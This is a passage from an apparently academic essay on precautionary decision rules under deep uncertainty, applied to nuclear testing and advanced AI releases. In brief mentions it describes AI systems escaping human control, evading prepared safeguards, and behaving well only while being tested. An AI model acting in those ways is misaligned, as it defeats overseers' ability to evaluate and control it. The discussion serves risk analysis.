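Hopster thinks that anyone with grounds for calling an outcome a real possibility has some evidence for it, and can in principle express that evidence as a probability, even if only as a very wide range. On this view, Gardiner's first condition must mean that probabilities are too unclear to calculate with, because nobody could satisfy his fourth condition if there were no probabilities at all. If every probability from 0.001% to 10% is realistic, Hopster thinks governments should concentrate on the 10%.

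Maximin can still be useful with this filter, even though its followers wanted to avoid relying on probabilities, because the filter needs much less information than an expected utility calculation. In the original deploy/hold table, a government that maximises expected utility has to know whether the danger's probability is above or below 7.3%. If it uses a credibility threshold of 0.1% and then maximin, it only has to know whether the probability is below 0.1%. Suppose the defensible estimates run from 0.5% to 50%. They can't settle the expected utility calculation, but they all lie above the threshold, so the catastrophe stays in the table and the government holds without any further judgement of probability.

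The filter brings back the continuity problem that Harsanyi found in maximin. A catastrophe with a 0.09% chance would be ignored, while one with a 0.11% chance could determine the whole decision. Hopster answers that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on either side. This helps with the clear cases but doesn't remove the jump. His version of the principle can soften the jump, because the strength of the precautions depends on how plausible and how severe the threat is. But a government that adjusts its precautions this way is no longer following pure maximin.

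A threshold also gives people a reason to describe dangers in whatever way suits them. Somebody who wants to dismiss a 1% danger could divide it into a hundred variants of 0.01% each, all below a 0.1% threshold. The government therefore has to apply the threshold to whole classes of similar catastrophes, and define those classes before it knows which side will benefit.

### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

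The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to decide whether there was a credible risk that it would burn the whole atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread. Calculations persuaded the physicists that this would not happen, and the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

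They compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, even assuming that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe. The losses came closest to the gains, at about 1.6 times as large, at temperatures far above what the bombs then under consideration could produce. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

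In 1942, before the calculations, atmospheric ignition passed the consistency test because nothing the physicists had established ruled it out. It also had a mechanism, since they knew that fusion releases energy. It did less well on Hopster's list because it had no precedent or independent evidence. Hopster suggests that more research may be the right precaution when findings are only preliminary, and the physicists did roughly that.

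By 1946 ignition failed the consistency test, if the calculation counted as background knowledge. The nitrogen mechanism had failed too, and no mechanism supported the vague worry that the air might burn in some other way. Carter and Peterson's second level is harder to satisfy. If the calculation was correct, the chance of ignition was essentially zero, so almost all the remaining danger came from the chance that the calculation was wrong. Hopster notes that the chance of a flaw in a scientific analysis can be much larger than the probability the analysis gives.

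Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was one chance in a thousand that the calculation was wrong, and one in a thousand that the atmosphere would then ignite. The overall chance of ignition was then one in a million. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that is an average of 2,300 deaths, which a wartime government might well accept. Maximin forbids any test if ignition stays in the table of possible outcomes, because the worst case of testing is the death of everyone. The decision under maximin therefore depends on whether a one-in-a-million chance counts as credible. Governments have since exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without igniting it, but nobody had that evidence in 1945.

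Excluding ignition seems reasonable only after the calculation. The physicists could do the calculation because they had a single, well-defined mechanism and could put an upper limit on it, but few worst cases outside physics are so easy to check.

### Writing and pricing AI catastrophes

A credibility test also needs a scenario to examine. Teller had supplied one, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the catastrophes advanced AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. People also tend to assume that nothing will be worse than the worst event on record, a tendency the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

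The proposed solution borrows from terrorism insurance in the United States. A federal programme asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario gives the place, the time and the wind, so the insurers have something definite to work with. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI regularly. An agency, which could be public or private, would write the scenarios, and a separate community of underwriters (people who estimate risks for insurers) would price them. Each round has six steps:

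1. The agency writes one scenario as a chain of events, with the human and machine actors, what each of them does and the setting. Ideally the chain has a turning point at which somebody could have prevented the loss.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
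4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk from catastrophes that people have either observed or imagined.
5. The agency publishes the scenario and the new figure.
6. The agency writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a chemical weapon. The terrorist's request to the model is a turning point, because a monitoring system could detect it and alert the security services. The scenario can help identify such points even if nobody trusts the price.

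Underwriters price a catastrophe by multiplying its expected frequency by the average loss. For example, if they expect a scenario once in a thousand years and put the loss at $500 billion, it adds $500 million a year to the estimated risk. An analyst who does no organised speculation and has only a 20% chance of thinking of this scenario would, on average, count $100 million of that amount and underestimate the risk by $400 million a year.

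Carpenter and colleagues prove this in general for a simplified mathematical model of catastrophic losses, in which analysts who do not speculate underestimate both the expected loss and how widely losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and the agency should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs to write and price. These results follow largely from the assumptions. The model measures the unspeculative analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, and it assumes that the underwriters' own errors average zero, so it can't show that the underwriters would be right about AI. Carpenter and colleagues also do not price an actual AI scenario.

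They do consider inflated estimates. When the writers and the underwriters are both too anxious, one exaggerated scenario can raise the total enough that a regulator would ban or delay AI. An analyst who never speculated might then do better. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the error. The remedy is to keep the two groups independent, so that the underwriters can give a frightening scenario a low probability, as they presumably would with the comet and the aliens.

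The terrorism exercise supports this remedy less than it first appears to. Insurers in the exercise mainly estimate their losses, but separating the two groups helps only if the underwriters can also judge probabilities. Insurers can look up the buildings they cover in Atlanta, but they have no similar records for estimating how often an AI system will help somebody attack a city. If Gardiner's first condition holds, the underwriters' probabilities are unreliable too. A detailed scenario also makes losses easier to estimate, but a bomb going off at one street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters would therefore have to price the class of attacks that the scenario represents.

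Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Catastrophes in their model occur independently, but a real attack might inspire others, or a power grid failure might spread to financial markets. Writers may keep inventing scenarios that resemble the ones they already know. An AI system with bad aims might avoid whatever people had prepared for, so the agency might have to keep some scenarios secret, which conflicts with the fifth step. There will also still be catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

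The method is also risk-neutral, so it treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a larger chance of a smaller loss when the expected losses are equal. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a world-ending scenario does not by itself justify the most restrictive response. If the underwriters' probabilities were reliable, a government could use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and would not need maximin. If they are not, the government can still ask the underwriters whether a class of catastrophes is likely enough to take seriously, which they have a better chance of answering.

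## Judging a single act or a whole series of acts

People can keep a danger below a credibility threshold by splitting it into small variants, and judging acts one at a time can have a similar effect without anybody cheating. Suppose a government ignores any catastrophe with a probability below 0.1%, and each release of a new technology carries a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. If the government considers each release separately, it ignores the catastrophe and deploys. If it treats three releases as one decision, the combined chance is about 0.15%, so it counts the catastrophe and, under maximin, does not deploy.

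### How cautious choices can add up to a reckless one

In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson concluded that precaution depends on how people frame a decision, and that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness".

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics can't tell whether a child has a viral infection, which the drugs won't help, or a bacterial one that could kill. If the worst likely result of prescribing is an upset stomach and the worst result of not prescribing is the child's death, a doctor following maximin will prescribe. But when every doctor reasons this way, bacteria become resistant, and eventually the drugs stop working for the children who need them. One prescription makes no noticeable difference to resistance, so no doctor counts it among the possible outcomes, though a health ministry choosing a prescribing policy for the whole country would.

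Many precautionary principles call for caution only once a possible harm is bad enough and likely enough, rather than applying maximin everywhere. In *Time for Caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that these principles also have a problem when applied to single acts. They are appealing partly because they seem to stop governments from putting off action on serious dangers. But risks large enough to trigger such a principle typically build up over many acts. If the principle is applied to each act separately, it may never call for caution, so it has to govern a whole sequence of choices.

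Thoma then argues that even such a principle encourages delay, partly because its threshold is vague. Suppose a government wants to keep the total chance of a catastrophe below "about 5%", and each act carries a chance of 0.1%. The fifty-first act raises the total from roughly 4.9% to 5.0%. It has a definite benefit, and nobody can show that it, rather than the fiftieth or the fifty-second, crosses the threshold.

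People also tend to ignore bygone risks, meaning those they have already survived. For example, a plan for 35 releases at 2% risk each would far exceed a government's 5% limit on total risk. After 33 releases, however, the remaining two carry only about 4% between them, so the government could approve them. It could then add two more releases and approve those for the same reason. Ignoring bygone risks isn't obviously irrational, since nobody can change the past, and expected utility theory ignores them too. But a limit on total risk doesn't restrict the risk people take over time if each risk stops counting once they have survived it.

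Expected utility has less trouble with small steps because it gives every small risk some weight, whereas a threshold rule ignores a risk just below the threshold each time. In the deploy/hold table, a 2% chance of catastrophe gives deployment an expected utility of 78, against 20 for holding. If the catastrophe were worse than −3,900, holding would have the higher expected utility at the first release, and we could see this without adding up the risks across the series. But the calculation requires probabilities, which are unavailable under deep uncertainty.

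### One AI model or the whole programme

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. One more slightly better model adds very little to the chance of human extinction and could be valuable in medicine or public services. Vredenburgh thinks that the precautionary principle, applied to that single choice, would probably require going ahead. This is a little too strong, because the choice doesn't trigger the principle and is therefore left to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would probably favour going ahead. If a government instead considers all decisions to develop and deploy advanced AI together, the risk may be large enough for the same principle to recommend caution.

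Vredenburgh points out that applying the principle to a single act and to a whole series leads to conflicting recommendations, so no option is right at both scopes. The principle doesn't specify which scope to use. She expects culture and other influences on people's time horizons to decide that, and she is pessimistic that politicians will take the long view, given humanity's record on climate change.

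The wider scope is better supported here, because a catastrophe is just as bad whether or not anyone was considering the series of acts that caused it. But the scope can be too wide. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observes that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. The combined risk from a century of street crossings might pass some threshold, but nobody would ban crossing the street. It makes more sense to group acts that could cause a catastrophe in the same way and that a single policy could control. Releases of advanced AI models roughly fit that description. Street crossings don't, because each could set off a different, unrelated accident.

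How the risks add up also depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, such as an AI system far more capable than people escaping their control, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together may change the climate irreversibly.

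Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack smart appliances to steal people's identities, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. The story describes a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

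Vredenburgh compares this to what happened in banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time an overstretched bank could borrow from the others, so nothing prompted stricter rules. By the time reserves were too low for such borrowing to work, the whole system was fragile.

Vredenburgh notes that decisive risks can also build up, because each new model is another chance for the same sudden disaster. Someone who examines one release at a time will see a tiny probability of an enormous harm. If the risk is accumulative, they will see a modest harm and no catastrophe, because the catastrophe depends on what all the systems do together.

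### Thirty-five releases at 2% each

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, said that his own might be as high as 2%.

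Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published the next month, he explained that it was not, and put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2% as well. He gave a similar or higher probability to the race playing a central role in saving humanity, and favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". Both figures apply to something very large, the first to a single bargain for all the answers and the second to the whole race.

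Häggström uses the Faust parameter more generally to mean the extinction risk from AI that a person finds acceptable. He warns against applying it separately to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of other companies' models. He writes that after "a few dozen releases", humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

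The arithmetic supports him. If each release carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophe, humanity survives *n* releases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the series is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 2%, this gives:

| Number of releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The figure of 51% is right only if the risks are independent, so that the thirty-fifth release still has a 2% chance of being fatal after 34 have gone well. But models of this kind may be either all safe or all fatal, with a 2% chance that they are fatal. The first release would then show which they are, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed.

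The total risk could also grow much faster than in the table, because Häggström's argument for taking the danger seriously depends on capability, and later models are more capable. If the risk began at 0.1% and doubled with every release, the chance of catastrophe over the first nine releases would be 43%. A good record would then be weak evidence that later releases are safe, since the early models were never very dangerous. Häggström made a similar point about safety tests in August 2025. He thought the tests seemed to have worked mainly because no model had yet been capable enough to challenge them properly.

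Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses repeated bets to answer another of Aaronson's arguments. Aaronson pointed out that activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s left the world more dependent on fossil fuels, and Alexander agrees that people often lose more by stopping a technology than by allowing it. He replies that this is a reason to make many bets on technology, but not to bet everything on one. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who has a 75% chance of winning each double-or-nothing coin flip. If the gambler stakes everything five times in a row, the average result is about $7,600, but there is a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. The Kelly rule, a formula from finance for sizing repeated bets, recommends staking half of one's money each time.

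A civilization can't risk only half of itself on a technology that might kill everyone, but it can make the bet safer or take it less often. Alexander doesn't conclude that it should never bet, because he also finds a world that never tries to build AI depressing.

### Policies, budgets and stopping points

One remedy is to judge policies instead of single acts. *The Vice of Procrastination* supports the view that people can assess the rationality of plans, policies and long-term projects just as they assess ordinary actions, even though a policy consists of separate steps with gaps between them, unlike a continuous act such as swimming. A government could ask which rule for releasing AI models it would be willing to follow for the next twenty years, and apply Gardiner's conditions to that rule.

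A government needs authority over all developers to do this. If six companies each release one model at an independent 2% risk, the total risk is about 11%, even though no company exceeds 2%. A regulator that only licenses one product at a time has no reason to consider the total. Even with the right authority, officials have to apply the policy one release at a time, and a single exception looks as harmless as a single release did. Developers can also split a large release into small updates, so the policy has to cover those too.

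A total risk budget avoids some of this by setting a limit on the combined risk first. If Aaronson's 2% had to cover 35 equally dangerous releases, each could carry a risk of at most 0.058%, or about one in 1,700. Some institution would have to track how much of the budget had been used, divide it among competing developers and refuse to reset it after each release that goes well. Developers who expect the budget to run out would also have a reason to hurry their releases.

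Measuring the risk is a worse problem. A budget of 5% allows two releases if each carries a 2% risk, but 512 if each carries a 0.01% risk. Häggström argues that tests before release can't show which figure is more accurate. Testers can try only a small part of what users will do, and a capable model might behave well only because it is being tested. The testers must also use the model before they know that it is safe. He thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small, and that none has done so. Under deep uncertainty, then, a risk budget mostly shows how much the decision depends on unreliable numbers.

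Accumulative risk has to be assessed differently, because the danger lies in the state of the whole system. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar measures of society's vulnerability to AI, but says they don't exist yet. Somebody would also have to decide how much fragility is too much. Kasirzadeh suggests using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert consensus and regular monitoring to set critical thresholds, but does not set any.

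The third remedy is to commit in advance to a stopping point. A limit such as "no more than ten releases without a new vote" is arbitrary, like a speed limit, but it works better than a vague threshold because everyone can see when somebody breaks it. It also doesn't require exact probabilities. However, the eleventh release will look like a small risk with a large benefit, and competitors may be about to release their own models. The commitment therefore needs an outside body with the power to enforce it and a law that is hard to change at the last minute.

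The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, shows how easily a commitment can fail to cover a whole series of acts. As Häggström describes it, OpenAI would rate a model's dangerous capabilities in four areas, take the highest rating as the model's overall risk level, and follow rules about what it could do with a model at that level. OpenAI set these rules itself, so it could rewrite them. The rules also applied to one model at a time, so a long run of models just under the limit would not break them.

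If nobody commits in advance, governments might still stop after an accident. Vredenburgh agrees that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban, but it would have to be bad enough to change policy without ending civilization. She adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims merely as a means. Accumulative risks may not give such a warning, since a weakened system can keep absorbing shocks until it collapses.

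## Choosing with a range of probabilities

A government may be unable to say whether a release carries a 2% risk or a 0.01% risk and still be confident that the risk is below 10%. Maximin doesn't use that knowledge because it depends only on payoffs. Expected utility requires someone to pick a single number from the range. Since the early 1950s, economists have developed rules that fall between these two and use a whole set of probabilities.

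### Ellsberg's urns

Much of the interest in these rules comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no set of probabilities can explain. His best-known case is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws one ball at random, and people choose between bet 1 and bet 2, and then between bet 3 and bet 4:

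| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, because the chances of winning bets 1 and 4 are known exactly. Bet 1 has a one-third chance of winning and bet 4 a two-thirds chance, but the chance could be anything from zero to two thirds for bet 2 and from one third to one for bet 3.

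But no single set of probabilities fits these preferences. If people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 because it is likelier to win, they must think red is more likely than black. If they prefer bet 4 to bet 3 for the same reason, they must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". Yellow appears in both, so they must think black is more likely than red. How much they value money doesn't matter, because every bet has the same two prizes. Harsanyi argued that choosing between two election bets commits a person to a judgement of probability. By that reasoning, the choices here commit people to two contradictory judgements.

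A Bayesian can call this a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. Ellsberg tried to rule that out by questioning economists and decision theorists who knew the axioms of expected utility and giving them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them but felt guilty about it. Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms, broke them and stuck to his choices. The sample was small and unusual, but *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that people make the same kind of choice in a version with two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

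Economists call the missing information "ambiguity", so the usual choices show ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg did not think people ought to be averse to ambiguity. A minority of those he asked consistently preferred the unknown odds, and he considered them just as reasonable.

Maximin can't explain the usual choices, because the worst outcome of every bet is $0 and a follower of maximin would be indifferent between them.

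### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each option by its lowest expected utility. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of an option *f* is

*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)],

where *C* is the set of admissible probability distributions, *u* is utility, and E*ₚ* is the average calculated with distribution *P*. The person chooses the option with the highest *J*. In Ellsberg's urn, treating dollars as utility, bet 1 has a value of about 33, bet 2 of 0, bet 3 of 33 and bet 4 of 67, so the rule gives the usual choices.

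Suppose the government in the deploy/hold table believes that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility of deploying | Expected utility of holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 20 |
| 5.5% | 39.5 | 20 |
| 10% | −10 | 20 |

The lowest expected utility of deploying is −10, so the government holds. If it used the midpoint of the range as its single estimate, it would deploy.

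Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, points out that maximin and expected utility are both special cases of this rule. If the government excludes no probability, *C* includes the distribution in which catastrophe is certain, so deploying has a lowest expected utility of −1,000 and the choice is the same as under maximin. If *C* contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. Between these extremes, the rule takes account of benefits that maximin ignores. If a safe deployment is worth +2,000 instead of +100, deploying has an expected utility of at least 1,700 across the 1% to 10% range, so the government deploys.

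Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from six axioms about preferences, and the article appeared in its final form in 1989. Four of the axioms are fairly standard:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive.
- A strict preference survives a small enough change in the odds.
- An option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between everything.

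The other two axioms concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds, such as a fair coin, decides which of two options a person gets. According to the axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the urn with unknown proportions, and dislikes both bets. Letting a coin toss decide the colour is a hedge, because a shortage of red balls means a surplus of black ones, so the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains.

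Ordinary expected utility rules out valuing a hedge, because its stronger independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes the preference between them. Mixing "red" with "black" gives the coin toss, while mixing "black" with itself still gives "black". So anyone who is indifferent between red and black would have to be indifferent between the coin toss and black, and the hedge would be worth nothing. *Certainty independence*, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced, keeps the requirement only where the third option pays the same in every state. A sure payment can't hedge against anything, so mixing it in gives no reason for the preference to change.

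The theorem is that a person obeys these axioms exactly when they choose as if by maxmin expected utility, for some utility function and some set *C*. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences determine *C* uniquely, provided *C* is required to be closed and convex (a convex set contains every average of its members).

This is the same kind of result as the one Harsanyi relied on, with the same limitation. *C* is whatever set fits the person's choices, and nothing in the theorem connects it with evidence. A timid government with good information could have the same *C* as a bold government with poor information. The theorem also doesn't show that governments should obey the axiom of uncertainty aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer another reading, in which *C* is the set of distributions possible in a statistical problem. On that reading, the axioms support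 the statistician Abraham Wald's advice to minimise the maximum loss when nobody knows the prior probabilities.

### Rules that look past the lowest estimate

Under maxmin expected utility, the decision in the deploy/hold table depends only on the 10% estimate from the range. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.001% would not change the decision. This seems wasteful, and several other rules use more of the range.

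The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities. If α is the weight on the lowest, deploying is worth

−10α + 89(1 − α) = 89 − 99α.

This falls below 20 when α exceeds about 0.70, so a government that gives the pessimistic figure three quarters of the weight holds, while one that gives it two thirds deploys. Public debate seems unlikely to settle which weight is right.

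Ellsberg proposed a different mixture, in which the chooser has a best estimate and a degree of confidence in it, ρ. The value of an option is ρ times its expected utility on the best estimate, plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility. With 5.5% as the best estimate, deploying is worth 39.5ρ − 10(1 − ρ), so the government deploys if its confidence is above about 61%. ρ is easier to argue about than α, since confidence in an estimate should depend on the quality of the evidence for it.

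The main alternative to maxmin expected utility is the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It uses the whole set of probabilities in three steps:

1. Calculate the option's expected utility for each probability *p* in the set.
2. Transform each result with a function φ that flattens out as utility rises, so that a low expected utility pulls the total down by more than an equally distant high one pulls it up.
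3. Average the transformed figures, using weights μ(*p*) for how plausible each probability is.

The value of the option is therefore the sum of μ(*p*) × φ(expected utility at *p*). The model can explain Ellsberg's choices because bet 1 has the same expected utility for every possible urn, while bet 2's expected utility varies and φ lowers its value as a result.

In the deploy/hold table, suppose the probability is either 1% or 10%, and the two are equally plausible. A convenient choice of φ is −*e*^(−*x*/*k*), where a smaller *k* means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. With *k* = 100, deploying is as good as a sure payoff of about 28, so the government deploys. With *k* = 30, deploying is only as good as a sure payoff of 10, so the government holds. As *k* grows very large, this equivalent payoff approaches 39.5, the expected utility at the average probability. As *k* shrinks towards zero,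 it approaches −10, the maxmin value.

The smooth model handles outlying opinions better than maxmin expected utility does. Suppose 99 scientists put the danger at 1%, one puts it at 10%, and the government weights them equally. Under the smooth model with *k* = 30, deploying is as good as a sure 82. Under maxmin expected utility, the lone scientist decides the matter as long as the government counts the 10% estimate as admissible.

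However, the smooth model needs the weights μ, which are probabilities of probabilities. People who can't say how likely a catastrophe is may also be unable to say how plausible each estimate is. If they can, averaging the estimates by those weights gives them a single probability. The smooth model suits a government that has well-grounded weights but still dislikes the disagreement between the estimates. Maxmin expected utility requires less under deep uncertainty, because the government only has to decide which probabilities to admit.

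### Who sets the range

That decision can determine whether the government deploys. In the deploy/hold table, if the top of the range is 7%, deploying is worth at least 23, so the government deploys. If the top is 8%, deploying may be worth only 12, so the government holds. The government has avoided naming a single probability, but it has to defend the upper end of its range as precisely as it would have had to defend that probability.

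Adding another probability estimate can lower an option's minimum expected payoff but never raise it. If holding has a fixed payoff, opponents of deployment need just one credible expert with a high estimate of the risk, while supporters have to get every such expert excluded. Governments therefore need a standard for judging which probability estimates are credible, as well as which catastrophes are. Under Hansson's demand for symmetry, a government that admits a pessimistic outlier about deployment should also admit one about holding.

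Ambiguity aversion also does not always favour precaution. Suppose a country runs an old industrial process with a well-measured 9% chance of catastrophe, and engineers offer a replacement with the same benefits and a chance somewhere between 1% and 10%. With the payoffs of the deploy/hold table, the old process is worth 1 and the replacement is worth −10 at the top of its range. If the country has to run one of them and judges each by its worst case, it keeps the old one, even though almost everything the engineers know suggests that the replacement is safer. Ambiguity aversion usually seems to support caution because dangerous technologies are often new and poorly understood, but safety measures can also be new and poorly understood.

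### Paying not to learn

A cautious government should usually want more information, and under maxmin expected utility it does in many cases. When the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, a perfect test would let the government deploy a safe technology and hold back a catastrophic one, for an expected utility of at least 92. Without the test, the government holds the technology back and gets 20.

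The trouble starts with information whose meaning is unclear. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is well established at 5%, so that deploying is worth 45. Scientists then propose a free study that will report either "warning" or "all clear". Nobody knows how reliable it is, only that it gives the right answer between 30% and 70% of the time. (It could be wrong more often than right if dangerous technologies are better at passing it.) If the study reports a warning and is right 70% of the time, the chance of catastrophe becomes

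(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 10.9%.

If the study is right only 30% of the time, the chance becomes 2.2%. An "all clear" produces the same two figures the other way round. So if the government updates each probability in its set separately, which is the usual method, it will believe after either report that the chance is between 2.2% and 10.9%. In the worst case, deploying is then worth −20, so the government will hold. It can predict this before the study begins, when it still prefers deploying, so it would give up as much as 25 units of utility to have the study cancelled.

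In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used problems of this kind to criticise the whole literature on ambiguity aversion. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) describes one of the 2009 examples, in which a naive chooser plans without foreseeing a later change of mind and ends up worse off, whatever happens, than under another available plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted that a sophisticated chooser, who predicts their own later choices, can escape this particular trap.

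Elga and Gustafsson argue that sophisticated choosers get exploited too. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing red from an urn with an unknown mix of colors, and would also rather bet against heads than against red. They are about to learn only whether the events match, meaning that both happen or neither does.

If the events match, a bet on heads and a bet on red win or lose together, so the person no longer has a reason to prefer heads. The bets against heads and against red also become equivalent. If the events don't match, the person may now like betting on red at least as much as betting on heads. Their original preference for heads over red then disappears whichever answer they get. Alternatively, they may still prefer betting on heads. But betting on heads now amounts to betting against red, and betting on red amounts to betting against heads,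 so they now prefer betting against red to betting against heads. Their original preference for betting against heads over betting against red then disappears whichever answer they get.

In both cases, the person has a preference today that they know they will lose tomorrow, whatever they learn. If they own the bet they prefer today, and it carries a small penalty, they can foresee that they will exchange it for the other bet. To prevent this, they pay a fee not to be told whether the events match, even though they could have kept the bet for free by refusing every offer.

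The argument assumes that the person can rank all the options and that, after learning something, they compare options only by what happens in the states that are still possible. Because it doesn't depend on how they represent ambiguity, it covers maxmin expected utility, the smooth model and any future theory that meets these assumptions. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to a money pump is, and they acknowledge many objections to the claim that such vulnerability is irrational.

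The study example requires only scientists with a proposal, so it isn't open to the objection that governments don't deal with bookmakers who know their preferences.

Another reply is "resolute choice", which means making a plan and keeping to it even after one's preferences change. The government would allow the study, ignore the result and deploy. This avoids the loss, but a minister would have trouble explaining why the government ignored a warning from a safety study it had commissioned.

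The economist Klaus Nehring gave a more radical answer in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. He thinks a rational person should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. He argues that robust choices depend on their context and may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. If he is right, some reversals are not mistakes. It is still hard to see why a government that wanted robust decisions would pay to prevent a study it could ignore.

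These arguments seem to me to tell against using maxmin expected utility mechanically, and much less against being careful when estimates disagree.

A government could ask what a study would add before commissioning it, and keep its original range of probabilities when the result has no clear meaning.

### Whether ignorance is the right reason for caution

In all of these models, caution depends on missing knowledge. The philosopher Lara Buchak would base it instead on risk-avoidance, which can apply even when every probability is known.

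Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains how this works. Start with the option's worst payoff, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. With *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², which Buchak uses as an illustration, improvements count for less when they are less certain. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, deploying is worth

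−1,000 + 1,100 × (1 − *p*)².

This falls below 20 when *p* exceeds about 3.7%, compared with 7.3% under expected utility. Good outcomes still matter, so if a safe deployment is worth +2,000, the government deploys as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 42%.

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, and that the differences matter most in a single gamble with very unequal outcomes. Over a long series of small bets, gains and losses average out, so cautious and bold people make much the same choices. Climate policy is closer to the single gamble, and it affects future people whose attitudes to risk nobody knows. She argues that when choosing for such people, we should presume they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person can be. The resulting policy accepts high costs to reduce even a fairly small chance of disaster, but still takes those costs into account.

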